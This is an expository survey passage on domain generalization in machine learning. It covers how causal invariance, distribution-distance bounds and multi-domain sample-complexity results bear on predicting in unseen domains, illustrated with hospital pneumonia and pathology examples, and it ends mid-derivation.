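# Domain generalization without test data: how causality, invariance and out-of-distribution performance are linked

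## The problem: predicting in a domain that has supplied no data

Domain generalization is the machine learning problem of using data from several known sources, such as hospitals, countries or cameras, to build a predictor that works on a new source from which there is no data. Researchers call each source a domain. One influential approach comes from the study of causality. The causes of an outcome should predict it in much the same way everywhere, so a predictor whose behaviour stays the same across the known domains should also work in the next one. Whether this reasoning is right depends on what exactly has to stay the same and how different the next domain may be.

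In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained a neural network on chest X-rays from two American hospital systems, the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH) and Mount Sinai. They tested it on new patients from those two systems and on patients from a third, in Indiana. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the model scores a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without it (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The AUC was 0.931 on the pooled test patients from NIH and Mount Sinai and 0.815 on the patients from Indiana.

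Most of the explanation lies in the first number, which the model reached partly by recognizing the hospital. At Mount Sinai 34.2% of X-rays carried a pneumonia label, against 1.2% at NIH, so a rule that ignores the image and ranks patients by hospital scores 0.861 on the pooled data. A separate network, trained to identify the hospital from the image, was right for more than 99.9% of X-rays from these two hospitals. Within a single hospital, the pneumonia model scored only 0.805 (Mount Sinai) and 0.733 (NIH). In Indiana it could no longer benefit from telling the two hospitals apart, but its 0.815 was no worse than its score within either of them.

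Zech and colleagues checked this by building artificial training sets of 10,000 patients from each system. When 5% of patients in both systems had pneumonia, the AUC was 0.739 on the training hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on the training hospitals and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. The Indiana figures are rough because that dataset had only 39 pneumonia cases, but this imprecision is far too small to explain the gap between internal and external scores when the rates differed.

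Newer and larger models have the same weakness. De Jong and colleagues (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten large networks for analysing tissue images and found that all of them strongly encode the medical centre an image came from. When a classifier built on such a network mistook one cancer type for another, the error was typically caused by images of the wrong type from the same centre. Images vary between centres because of differences in staining, scanners, surgical technique and laboratory protocol, according to *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026). Performance can drop even between hospitals that share a protocol. *Pathogen prevalence, feature composition and cross-centre generalisability of machine learning diagnostic models* covers seven hospitals in one Chinese province with a common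 surveillance protocol and laboratory workflow; holding out each hospital in turn lowered the average AUC from 0.770 to 0.684.

### Risk in one domain and over many

Write $X$ for the features, which the predictor sees, and $Y$ for the label, which it has to predict. A domain $e$ is then a joint distribution $P^e(X,Y)$, the definition that Sheth, Moraffah and colleagues (2022), in *Domain Generalization*, use; many papers say "environment" instead. Given a loss $\ell$ that measures how wrong a single prediction is, the risk of a predictor $f$ in domain $e$ is its expected loss there:

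$$R^e(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P^e}\big[\ell(f(X),Y)\big].$$

Nobody can compute this exactly from finite data. Ordinary training, known as empirical risk minimization (ERM), pools the $n$ training examples and picks the predictor with the smallest average loss on them:

$$\min_f\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(f(x_i),y_i).$$

The classical justification for ERM assumes that the training examples and the future cases are independent draws from one distribution. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Out-Of-Distribution Generalization*, write this equality of training and test distributions as $P_{\text{tr}}(X,Y)=P_{\text{te}}(X,Y)$. If it holds, then with enough data and a class of predictors that is not too rich, low average loss in training means low risk in use. If it doesn't, the theory gives no such guarantee. The 0.931 was a good estimate of how well the model ranks a mixture of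 NIH and Mount Sinai patients. It came from patients the model had never seen, so the problem is not overfitting in the usual sense. More patients from the same two systems would only have given a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity.

So what should the learner minimize? Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, take the worst case over a set $\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}$ of possible domains, of which the training domains are a small part:

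$$R^{\text{OOD}}(f)=\max_{e\in\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}}R^e(f),$$

where OOD stands for "out of distribution". The main alternative is the average risk, $\mathbb{E}_{e\sim Q}\,R^e(f)$, for some probability distribution $Q$ over domains.

The choice between average and worst-case error can reverse a ranking. Suppose predictor A errs on 5% of patients in nine hospitals and on 45% in a tenth, while predictor B errs on 12% in all ten. A has the lower average error (9% against 12%), but B has the lower worst-case error (12% against 45%). Without the tenth hospital, A is better on both criteria. Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, object to both criteria because a good average can hide failure in a large share of domains, and guarding against the worst case often sacrifices accuracy for the sake of domains that will rarely occur.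 They propose minimizing the level of risk that a predictor stays below with a chosen probability, say 90%, on a randomly drawn domain. This still requires the training and test domains to be drawn from the same $Q$.

None of these criteria can work without some assumption about how domains differ. *Rural Readiness* (Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu, 2026), which is about diagnostic tools for rural populations with little data of their own, gives a simple example. If all the observed populations are identical and the unobserved one is markedly different, observing more populations does not help. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) points out that because the test domain supplies no data, every method has to assume that something stays the same across the training and test domains, though methods differ in what they assume.

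### What the learner may see

Several related problems also involve a change of domain. They differ in what data are available from the test domain (where the predictor will be used) and when.

| Setting | Data from the training domains | Data from the test domain before use | During use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain generalization | labelled | none | predictor stays as it is |
| Unsupervised domain adaptation | labelled | unlabelled | predictor stays as it is |
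| Supervised domain adaptation | labelled | labelled, usually few | predictor stays as it is |
| Test-time adaptation | labelled, for the initial training | none | predictor adjusts to unlabelled cases as they arrive |

The "none" in the first row rules out even using the test domain to choose between finished models or tune their settings, a rule that is easy to break by accident. Test-time adaptation also starts with a model trained without test-domain data, but the model keeps changing once it is in use (Xiao and Snoek, 2024, *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time*). *Tent* (Wang et al., 2020) adjusts a trained model so that its predictions on the incoming unlabelled cases become more confident, without going back to the training data.

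Researchers therefore judge adaptation and generalization by different standards. In adaptation, the test domain is one fixed distribution. Researchers compare the learned predictor with the best predictor for that distribution, and they can prove error bounds that depend on how far the distribution lies from the training data. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* that a predictor designed to guard against every conceivable domain may perform worse than one fitted to the actual test domain, once some data from that domain are available.

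In domain generalization, the learner must predict well across the whole set of environments $\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}$. The data do not reveal that set, so someone has to specify it. Arjovsky and colleagues include all possible experimental conditions, even hypothetical ones in which someone switches off the Sun. A hospital buying a predictor would want a narrower set. Any claim that a predictor "generalizes" is relative to such a set, and the word may well refer to different sets in different papers.

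### How domains come to differ

One way to describe a set of domains is to say which part of the joint distribution may change. Xiao and Snoek list four kinds of shift:

- Covariate shift: the features $P(X)$ change and $P(Y\mid X)$ stays the same, as when a hospital sees older patients but age and symptoms mean what they meant before.
- Label shift: the label frequencies $P(Y)$ change and $P(X\mid Y)$ stays the same, as when a disease becomes more common but looks no different.
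- Concept shift: the relation $P(Y\mid X)$ changes and $P(X)$ stays the same, as when two hospitals label identical images by different rules.
- Conditional shift: $P(X\mid Y)$ changes and $P(Y)$ stays the same, as when a disease shows itself differently in another population.

Real domains usually differ in more than one of these ways. In the pneumonia data, prevalence differed thirtyfold between the training hospitals. The equipment also differed, and so did the labelling, because the procedure for Mount Sinai counted an X-ray as positive even when the radiologist's report only raised pneumonia as a possibility.

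Causal models describe the same differences by their origin. A structural causal model is a set of equations, one for each variable, that give the variable as a function of its direct causes (its "parents") and some random noise. Arjovsky and colleagues use a model with three variables:

$$X_1\leftarrow \text{noise of variance }\sigma^2,\qquad Y\leftarrow X_1+\text{noise of variance }\sigma^2,\qquad X_2\leftarrow Y+\text{noise of variance }1.$$

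The arrows are assignments, so changing $X_1$ changes $Y$, but changing $X_2$ does not. For example, $X_1$ could be exposure to the sun, $Y$ the severity of skin cancer and $X_2$ a symptom. A feature that is an effect of the label, like $X_2$, is called anti-causal. The graph below shows the model in its bottom row and adds a fourth variable, $U$, that is not in the original.

```
   U   (unobserved)
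  ↙ ↘
X₁ → Y → X₂
```

An intervention changes one or more of the equations. In the causal account of domain generalization, all domains share one model, and each domain results from its own interventions on that model. Specifying $\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}$ then means saying which equations may change and by how much. Arjovsky and colleagues allow any change to the equations of $X_1$ and $X_2$, but let only the amount of noise in $Y$ vary, up to some limit.

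On their two training domains, with $\sigma^2=10$ and $\sigma^2=20$, in equal shares and without $U$, linear ERM with squared error gives the cause $X_1$ a weight of 1/16 and the symptom $X_2$ a weight of 15/16. Its risk is about 0.92 in the first domain and 0.96 in the second. A predictor that outputs $X_1$ does much worse, with risks of 10 and 20. In a domain with $\sigma^2=0.1$, however, the ERM predictor still has a risk of 0.88, while the predictor that outputs $X_1$ has a risk of 0.1. If an intervention sets $X_2$ to a million for everyone, the ERM predictor is off by more than 900,000, while the other predictor's error is unchanged. As Arjovsky and colleagues observe, the predictor that outputs $X_1$ is the only one with a finite worst-case risk over the full set of domains. This result depends on which domains the set includes. If $\sigma^2$ could only vary between 10 and 20 and nothing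 else could change, ERM would have a much lower worst-case risk than the predictor that outputs $X_1$.

A hidden confounder $U$, an unrecorded variable that influences both a feature and the label, can make a cause of the label an unreliable predictor of it. Suppose $U$ is skin type. Heavy sun exposure suggests darker skin, and hence lower risk, in a country where fair-skinned people keep out of the sun, but not in one where they sunbathe. The same recorded exposure then goes with different rates of cancer in the two countries, even though the equation for $Y$ is identical in both.

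### Three meanings of "invariance"

Most methods for domain generalization look for something invariant across the training domains, but they differ in what that is. Let $\varphi(X)$ be what the predictor keeps from the features, which may be a subset of them or a summary learned by a neural network. Wang and Veitch (2022), in *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning*, distinguish several requirements that are all called invariance, and three of them matter most here. Each suits a different causal structure, and they often conflict.

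*Invariance of the feature distribution* requires $P^e(\varphi(X))$ to be the same in every domain. In Wang and Veitch's example, a model predicts from the text of a product review whether a reader found it helpful. Cheerful people may write a larger share of book reviews than of electronics reviews, and may also judge reviews more kindly. The part of the text that cheerfulness does not affect can have the same distribution for both products.

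*Invariance of the features given the label* requires $P^e(\varphi(X)\mid Y)$ to be the same across environments. This suits anti-causal problems, such as detecting diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. A screening system in 11 Thai clinics performed unevenly, partly because room lighting, worn cameras and inconsistent use of eye drops altered the photographs. Damaged blood vessels should be equally common among patients with the disease in every clinic, regardless of the lighting.

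*Invariance of the label given the features* requires $P^e(Y\mid\varphi(X))$ to be the same in every domain $e$, so patients with the same values of $\varphi(X)$ have the same chance of the disease wherever they are. This condition suits prediction from medical tests, some of which reflect causes of the disease and some its effects, when $\varphi$ keeps only the direct causes.

A difference in prevalence is enough to make these requirements conflict. If a finding appears in 80% of pneumonia patients and 10% of other patients in every hospital, its distribution given the label is invariant. But a patient with the finding has pneumonia with probability 81% at Mount Sinai, where prevalence is 34.2%, and 9% at NIH, where it is 1.2%, so the distribution of the label given the finding is far from invariant.

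The conflict is clearer in the model with $X_1$, $Y$ and $X_2$. The spread of both features, and of any weighted sum of them, changes between the two training domains, so a linear method that requires an invariant feature distribution cannot use either feature. A method that requires invariance given the label keeps the effect, $X_2$, because it is always $Y$ plus noise of variance 1, and rejects the cause, $X_1$. A method that requires a stable relation from features to label keeps $X_1$ and rejects $X_2$, because the expected value of $Y$ given $X_1$ is $X_1$ in both domains, while the best coefficient for predicting $Y$ from $X_2$ alone changes from 0.95 to 0.98.

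The causal argument uses invariance of the label given the features. It assumes that the process producing the label from its direct causes stays the same while the rest of the system changes. A feature is stable if its relation to the label is the same in every domain considered, and unstable (many papers say "spurious") if that relation changes. An invariant predictor is one built on stable features. Some authors require the whole distribution of $Y$ given the features to match across domains, while others require only its mean to match. The example meets only the weaker requirement, because the noise around $X_1$ doubles from one training domain to the other.

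An invariant predictor can still be a poor one. In the same example, predicting zero for everyone is also invariant. An invariant predictor can also use features that are not direct causes. Kostin and colleagues describe two patient populations that differ in skin tone, which changes how one symptom of skin cancer appears but may not affect another. If the second symptom is unaffected, adding it to the causes keeps the predictor invariant and can make it more accurate. Data from the training population cannot show whether that symptom is unaffected in the other population. Determining this requires knowing the causal graph and which equations have changed.

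## Guarantees that use no causal assumptions

Much of the theory of learning across domains does not require a causal graph, which few hospitals, for example, could draw for their own data. This theory offers two kinds of guarantee. One depends on the distance between the training domain and the test domain. The other treats domains as random draws from a population, so the training domains provide information about unseen ones, much as a sample of voters does about an electorate.

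### A bound from the distance between two domains

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a bound that underlies many later methods. It involves one training domain $S$, one test domain $T$ and labels that are either 0 or 1. The learner picks a classifier $f$ from a fixed class $\mathcal{H}$, such as all linear rules, and risk is the probability of a wrong label. For every $f$ in the class,

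$$R^T(f)\ \le\ R^S(f)+\tfrac12\,d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(S,T)+\lambda.$$

Here $R^S(f)$ is the error in the training domain. The distance compares how often two classifiers disagree in each domain:

$$\tfrac12\,d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(S,T)=\sup_{f,f'\in\mathcal{H}}\Big|P^S\big(f(X)\neq f'(X)\big)-P^T\big(f(X)\neq f'(X)\big)\Big|.$$

It is large if, for example, two classifiers agree on nearly every patient in $S$ but often disagree in $T$. The last term, $\lambda=\min_{f\in\mathcal{H}}\,[R^S(f)+R^T(f)]$, is the combined error of $f^*$, the classifier that does best on the two domains together.

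Suppose $f$ errs on 5% of patients in the training hospital. Two classifiers disagree on 2% of patients there and on 20% in the new hospital, and no other pair's disagreement rate changes more. The classifier with the lowest total error across the two hospitals errs on 1% of patients in one and 2% in the other. Then $f$ errs on at most 5 + 18 + 3 = 26% of patients in the new hospital.

The proof combines three inequalities. Whenever $f$ errs on a patient in $T$, either $f^*$ errs as well or the two disagree, so $R^T(f)$ is at most $R^T(f^*)$ plus their rate of disagreement in $T$. By the definition of the distance, this rate is at most their rate of disagreement in $S$ plus half the distance. In $S$ they disagree only where one of them errs, which happens with probability at most $R^S(f)+R^S(f^*)$.

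Ben-David and colleagues also give a version that uses the largest difference in probability over all possible sets of cases. Nobody can estimate that quantity accurately from finite samples of arbitrary distributions, and it counts differences that no classifier in $\mathcal{H}$ could detect. Disagreement rates avoid both problems if the class has a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of cases that its classifiers can label in every possible way. One can then estimate the distance from unlabelled samples of the two domains. In practice, one trains a classifier to tell the domains apart, and the better it does, the greater the distance.

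The guarantee is still loose. With a VC dimension of 10 and 10,000 unlabelled cases from each domain, the allowance for sampling error alone is 0.57 at 95% confidence. Reducing it to 0.07 takes about a million cases from each domain.

A large distance can also make the bound useless. Zech and colleagues' second network recognized the hospital in more than 99.9% of X-rays from NIH and Mount Sinai. If $\mathcal{H}$ contains such a network and the rule that always answers 0, half the distance between those hospitals is close to its maximum of 1, and the bound allows any error. Kostin and colleagues note that such guarantees can be vacuous when a shift is large but affects only part of the system.

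Estimating the training error $R^S(f)$ requires only labelled training data, but estimating the distance requires features from both domains, and estimating $\lambda$ requires labels from both. In unsupervised domain adaptation, the learner can therefore estimate every term except $\lambda$, which it has to assume is small. In domain generalization, it can estimate only the training error.

The missing $\lambda$ matters because it indicates whether learning from $S$ could work for $T$ at all. If two hospitals see identical X-rays and label them by opposite rules, any X-ray a classifier gets right in one hospital it gets wrong in the other, so $\lambda$ is 1. A few labelled test cases help because the learner can then minimize a weighted sum of training and test error. As the weight on the test cases grows, the distance and $\lambda$ both matter less.

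### Matching the features across domains

The bound suggests training a network to compute features $\varphi(X)$ that have the same distribution in both domains. The distance measured on those features is then zero, and the learner can concentrate on reducing the training error. Ganin and colleagues (2016) did this by training two networks against each other. One predicts from the features which domain a case came from, while the other produces the features and is trained to make those predictions fail. In domain generalization, the learner can only match the training domains to each other, and the match may not extend to the test domain.

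This approach leaves out $\lambda$, which can grow as the features change. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives a one-dimensional example. In the training domain, $x$ is uniform between −1 and 0, and the label is 1 above −1/2. In the test domain, $x$ is uniform between 1 and 2, and the label is 1 below 3/2. A classifier that outputs 1 between −1/2 and 3/2 is perfect in both. Adding 1 to $x$ in the training domain and subtracting 1 in the test domain makes both domains uniform between 0 and 1, but the label is then 1 in the upper half for the training domain and in the lower half for the test domain. Every classifier's two error rates now add up to 1, so the transformation has raised $\lambda$ from 0 to 1 while reducing the distance between the domains to zero.

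In that example, half the cases have label 1 in each domain. When label frequencies differ, matching causes errors for a simpler reason. Take hospital A with 100 sick patients out of 1,000 and hospital B with 400 out of 1,000. Suppose one laboratory finding is present in every sick patient and in nobody else, so that perfect prediction is possible in both places. The finding has a frequency of 10% at A and 40% at B, so a method that insists on matched features has to discard it. If $\varphi(X)$ has the same distribution at both hospitals, any classifier built on it flags the same share of patients as sick at both. The number of errors at a hospital is at least the difference between the number of patients flagged and the number who are sick:

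| Patients flagged at each hospital | Errors at A, at least | Errors at B, at least | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 300 | 300 |
| 250 | 150 | 150 | 300 |
| 400 | 300 | 0 | 300 |

The classifier's error rates at A and B add up to at least 30 percentage points, the difference in label frequency between the two. If it is perfect at A, it misses at least 300 of the 400 sick patients at B.

Zhao and colleagues prove a more general result that also covers imperfect matches. It uses the Jensen-Shannon distance $d_{\mathrm{JS}}$, a measure of the difference between two distributions that runs from 0 to 1. If the labels differ at least as much between the domains as the features $Z=\varphi(X)$ do, then

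$$R^S+R^T\ \ge\ \tfrac12\Big(d_{\mathrm{JS}}(P^S_Y,P^T_Y)-d_{\mathrm{JS}}(P^S_Z,P^T_Z)\Big)^2.$$

For the two hospitals with perfectly matched features, the right-hand side is about 0.05, far below the 0.30 that comes from counting patients. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their lower bound on the combined error is not always the tightest. Still, for a given difference in label frequency, the bound rises as the features match more closely.

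They also trained networks like those of Ganin and colleagues to read digits from one image collection and tested them on another. Accuracy on the test collection rose steeply in fewer than ten iterations and then slowly declined, while training accuracy kept improving. The digits occur with different frequencies in the three collections, so the decline fits the theorem, though the collections differ in other ways too. Test accuracy declined similarly when they deliberately unbalanced the data.

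In *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift*, Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues (2020) extended the result to any number of classes. As a remedy, they proposed using features that have the same distribution *given the label* in the training and test data, as the laboratory finding does at the two hospitals. The training and test error rates then add up to at most twice the highest training error rate on any single class.

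Without test labels, the learner cannot check the condition directly, so Tachet des Combes and colleagues reweight the training examples until their label frequencies match those of the test domain. In the example, each sick patient at A would count four times and each healthy one two thirds. The weights are $w=C^{-1}\mu$, where $C$ is the table of predicted against true labels in the training domain and $\mu$ contains the frequencies of the predicted labels in the test domain. Computing $\mu$ requires unlabelled test cases, so this method can be used for adaptation but not for generalization.

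In domain generalization, the learner knows the labels in the training domains and can match features given the label there, but it cannot verify that the match holds in the test domain. If it matches the plain feature distributions instead, its error may already increase in the training domains. The frequency of pneumonia labels was 1.2% at NIH and 34.2% at Mount Sinai, so with perfectly matched features the error rates at the two sites add up to at least 33 percentage points. Calling everyone healthy without looking at the X-ray gives a sum of 35.4 points.

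### Domains as random draws

A different approach is to assume that the training and test domains are independent draws from one population of domains, with distribution $Q$. Blanchard, Lee and Scott formulated the problem this way in *Generalizing from several related classification tasks to a new unlabeled sample* (2011) because they were interested in sorting cells from medical samples. Each patient is a domain with a distribution of cell measurements, and the label may indicate whether a cell is a lymphocyte. After training on several patients whose cells experts have labelled, the predictor has to sort the cells of a new patient.

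Their predictor has two inputs, the case $x$ and the whole unlabelled sample from $x$'s domain. The pneumonia finding from the previous section, present in 80% of patients with the disease and 10% of others, shows why the sample is useful. If about 34% of a hospital's patients have the finding, the prevalence of pneumonia there must be about 34%, and a patient with the finding has pneumonia with probability 81%. If only about 11% have it, prevalence is about 1% and the probability drops to 9%. A predictor that uses only $x$ has to give the same answer in both hospitals, but adding the sample as an input lets it distinguish them.

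*Domain Generalization by Marginal Transfer Learning* (2017) develops this approach from the hypothesis that a domain's feature distribution carries information about how to label its cases. The method's error approaches the best possible as the number of training domains, the size of their samples and the size of the unlabelled test sample all grow. The hypothesis fails if two domains have the same feature distribution but different labelling rules, because the extra input is then identical in both.

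Blanchard, Lee and Scott's paper is a founding work of domain generalization, but its predictor uses data from the test domain, which the strict definition of the problem does not allow. *Towards Context-Aware Domain Generalization* (2023) therefore places this family of methods between domain adaptation and domain generalization.

*Domain Generalization via Invariant Feature Representation* (Muandet et al., 2013) presents a method that learns a shared set of features from the training domains, without a test sample. The paper adapts the 2011 analysis to derive guarantees for finite samples. The method selects features whose distributions differ little between domains, so it relies on the domains being similar once their data is transformed into these features.

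Both lines of work control only the average error over test domains, so a model could still fail in a sizeable share of them.

### How many domains are enough

Each domain counts as a single observation for learning how domains vary, so more patients from the same hospitals do not make up for having few hospitals. Unlimited data from 20 hospitals would give the learner exact knowledge of only 20 distributions. Suppose that 5% of hospitals use a scanner on which the predictor fails. A random sample of 20 hospitals would miss all of them with probability $0.95^{20}$, or 36%, whether each hospital supplies a hundred patients or a million. With 60 hospitals, the probability falls to 5%.

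In *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025) work out how many such observations a learner needs. They assume that some classifier in $\mathcal{H}$ has a reasonably low error in every domain of the population, but make no other assumption about how the domains are related. The learner must find a classifier whose error stays below a threshold $\tau$, say 30%, in nearly all domains. This guarantee is stronger than a low average error, though it may allow quite a high error in each domain.

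Pooled ERM can miss an error target in many domains even when another available classifier meets it in all of them. Suppose there are only two classifiers, one with an error of 30% in every domain and one with an error of 0 in half of the domains and 50% in the others. ERM picks the second because its average error is 25%, so it misses a 30% target in half of all domains. Dwork and colleagues instead minimize the largest error over the training domains, which selects the first classifier.

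The number of domains required depends on a quantity called the domain shattering dimension. For the threshold $\tau$ and a margin $\rho$, the class shatters a set of domains if, for every subset, it contains a classifier with error below $\tau-\rho$ on each domain in the subset and above $\tau$ on each of the others. The dimension, written $d_{\mathrm{dom}}$ here, is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. Shattering a set of two hospitals, for example, takes four classifiers: one that works in both, one only in the first, one only in the second and one in neither. If the class shatters a large set of hospitals, success in some of them is no evidence of success in the others.

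After training on $n$ random domains, with enough data from each to estimate errors accurately, the classifier chosen by Dwork and colleagues' method exceeds the error threshold in a share of the population of at most

$$O\!\left(\frac{d_{\mathrm{dom}}\log^2 n+\log(1/\delta)}{n}\right),$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. This requires the universally good classifier to beat the threshold by slightly more than the margin. Halving the share of bad domains takes roughly twice as many training domains. A lower bound shows that no method can do much better, apart from the squared logarithm. It applies to a slightly stricter error threshold, and the proof may add a few artificial domains to the family.

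The dimension is at most of order $d_{\mathrm{VC}}\log(1/\rho)$. For a fixed margin, it is at most proportional to the class's ordinary VC dimension, though for some classes it grows without limit as the margin shrinks to zero. A class that is learnable within one domain is therefore learnable across domains, as long as it contains a universally good classifier. Often far fewer domains are enough. If a thousand hospitals fall into five kinds, and every relevant classifier has nearly the same error in all hospitals of one kind, the dimension is at most five. The learner doesn't need to know which hospital is of which kind. The distance between domains used here is a refined form of the one in Ben-David and colleagues' bound.

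This is hard to apply because the dimension, like the VC dimension, is generally hard to compute. A hospital network with data from 12 sites could not easily find out whether 12 is enough. Also, ERM does not fail in every setting as it does in the two-classifier example. Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu's *Rural Readiness* cites work by Rosenfeld and colleagues (2021) and Gouk and colleagues (2022) on formal settings in which specialized methods cannot fundamentally improve on pooled ERM.

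### How many examples, and from which domains

*Rural Readiness* drops the assumption of random draws and lets an adversary choose both the $k$ training domains and the test domain. No absolute guarantee is possible under these conditions, so Dwork and colleagues set a relative goal. If some classifier has an error of at most $\alpha$, say 5%, in every training domain, then each training domain rules out all classifiers whose error there exceeds a looser limit $\beta$, say 10%. Without further assumptions, the training data give no reason to prefer one of the remaining classifiers to another. The learner's goal is therefore to do about as well on the test domain as the worst of them. This guarantee is useful if all the remaining classifiers work in the test domain, but it may guarantee nothing if some of them fail there.

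Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the total number of labelled examples needed in the worst case is

$$\frac{\beta}{(\beta-\alpha)^2}\cdot k\,\big(d_{\mathrm{VC}}+\log(1/\delta)\big).$$

The factor $k$ comes from a construction in which every classifier but one fails in exactly one training domain. To find the exception, the learner has to collect enough data in every domain to rule out the classifiers that fail there.

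The factor $k$ becomes $1/\gamma$ if the comparison also includes classifiers that exceed the limit in a small fraction $\gamma$ of the training domains. With 1,000 training hospitals and a tolerance of 1%, the factor falls from 1,000 to 100, and the learner does not have to collect data from every hospital. However, the guarantee is weaker, because the worst classifier in the larger set may do worse on the test domain.

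These totals count labelled examples. When the domains are random draws, the number of hospitals must still grow with the domain shattering dimension. If $\gamma$ and the error limits are fixed, the total number of labels depends on the VC dimension but not on the number of hospitals, whereas the 2025 method, as analysed, needs a full-sized sample from each hospital. The share of the population in which the classifier may fail rises by about $\gamma$.

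In the worst case, a few labelled cases from the test domain do not reduce the number of training examples needed. That number stays the same until the test sample is of order $(d_{\mathrm{VC}}+\log(1/\delta))/\varepsilon^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is the extra error allowed, and a test sample of that size is large enough to learn from on its own. However, partial causal knowledge can make a small test sample more useful.

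Two other papers from 2026 address the number of examples per domain, but both have errors in their main proofs. Zheng (2026), in *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?*, derives a rule for the number of examples $N$ that each of $E$ training domains should supply:

$$N\ \ge\ \frac{a}{E}+b,$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the desired accuracy and the complexity of the class. More domains would reduce the number needed from each, down to a floor of $b$. The proof assumes that a single classifier fitted to the pooled data has no more training error than separate classifiers fitted to each domain, when in fact it has at least as much. Two domains with the same features and opposite labels are a counterexample to the theorem. Each has a perfect classifier of its own, while any shared classifier has an average error of one half, however large $N$ becomes. The rule may hold under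 stronger assumptions, but the paper does not establish it.

*Can Domain Generalization be Guaranteed in Small-Sample Learning?* (2026), also by Zheng, is about training with a penalty on complex predictors. Its central quantity is stability, $\beta_{\mathrm{st}}$, the most that a predictor's average training error can change when one training domain replaces another. For $E$ training domains with $N$ examples each, Zheng bounds the gap between expected and observed error in those domains by $\beta_{\mathrm{st}}\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/(2EN)}$. This bound misapplies McDiarmid's inequality, a standard result on how far a function of independent quantities can stray from its mean. With Zheng's definition of stability, the inequality gives $\beta_{\mathrm{st}}\sqrt{E\ln(1/\delta)/2}$, which is larger by a factor of $E\sqrt{N}$, or 100 for 10 domains with 100 examples each.

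Even with correct proofs, Zheng's bounds on test error would have another problem. Both include a term for the average distance between the training and test domains, and Zheng concedes that nothing can be done about this term without test data. In the small-sample paper, this term exceeds the largest possible loss once the average distance passes 0.35, and the distance can be as high as 0.83.

### A test domain from outside the population

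The guarantees for random draws apply to a test domain drawn from the same population as the training domains. They do not cover a hospital that installs a new type of scanner if no hospital in that population had one. Sampling more hospitals from the population gives a more accurate estimate of it, but does not extend the guarantees to the hospital with the new scanner.

This can be serious in the model with a cause $X_1$, a label $Y$ and a symptom $X_2$. Suppose that $\sigma^2$ lies between 10 and 20 in every domain of the population and nothing else varies. A learner that minimizes the largest risk over the training domains gives the symptom a weight between 10/11 and 20/21, and gives the cause the small remainder. This is a good choice for that population, and the learner would keep making it if it had more domains from the population. But it would fail as badly as ERM in the domain where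 an intervention sets $X_2$ to a million for everyone.

The training errors give no reason to prefer the predictor that outputs $X_1$. It can be trusted in the new domain because the intervention leaves the equation for $Y$ unchanged, but a theory based only on error rates and distances between distributions cannot express this.

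## Why the direct causes of a label predict it stably

Economists faced a version of this problem in the 1930s and 1940s, when formulas that fitted past data closely often failed as soon as a policy or an institution changed. They reasoned that only some relations between quantities survive a change elsewhere in the system, and that a good fit to past data does not show which ones will.

### From autonomous relations to independent mechanisms

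In *The Degree of Permanence of Economic Laws* (1944), the economist Trygve Haavelmo illustrated the idea with a car. Speed tests on a flat, dry road would yield an accurate formula linking the position of the gas pedal to the car's top speed. The formula would be good enough for driving on that road, but it could fail whenever any working part of the car changed. The laws of friction and thermodynamics would still hold. Haavelmo called such laws highly autonomous, a term he took from a 1938 paper by Ragnar Frisch.

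Haavelmo also stated the idea formally. Suppose several equations describe an economy, and a reform replaces one of them while the others still hold. An economist could also have solved the original system, writing each dependent variable as a formula in the variables that come from outside the system. These formulas fit the old data just as well as the original equations, but replacing a single equation generally changes all the formulas. Haavelmo called a relation that combines several others "confluent". It is never more autonomous than the relations it combines, and is usually less so.

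A year earlier, Haavelmo had used the same reasoning to predict the effect of a policy. If a government adjusts its spending to hold national income at a chosen level, the equation for income changes, while those for consumption and private investment stay the same. According to *Trygve Haavelmo and the Emergence of Causal Calculus* (Pearl, 2014), every formalism of causal inference now in use rests on this step of changing one equation and keeping the rest. Researchers often call the underlying property modularity.

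Modularity means that an equation can stay fixed while others change, but it doesn't guarantee that it will. Haavelmo distinguished a relation's autonomy, which concerns hypothetical changes, from its persistence, which depends on the changes that actually occur. The pedal formula, for example, may hold for years if the car stays on flat roads and nothing wears out. Haavelmo thought there was no purely logical or mathematical test for autonomy, and that searching for autonomous relations was an art that requires factual knowledge.

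Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012), in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, added the assumption that the mechanism that turns a cause into an effect is independent of the distribution of the cause. Neither contains information about the other, so a change in one is no reason to expect a change in the other. Their example is splicing, a step in how cells process genetic information. The basic mechanism may be the same in two species whose genomes differ, so a model of it could carry over from one species to the other. The assumption may be wrong in a particular case.

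### Deriving the invariance

Let $X_{\text{pa}}$ be the direct causes of the label and write the label's equation as $Y\leftarrow g(X_{\text{pa}},N_Y)$, where $N_Y$ is noise. Bühlmann (2020), in *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*, sets three conditions. The function $g$ is the same in every domain, the noise is independent of the direct causes within each domain, and the noise has the same distribution in every domain. For any domain $e$ and any values $x$ and $y$,

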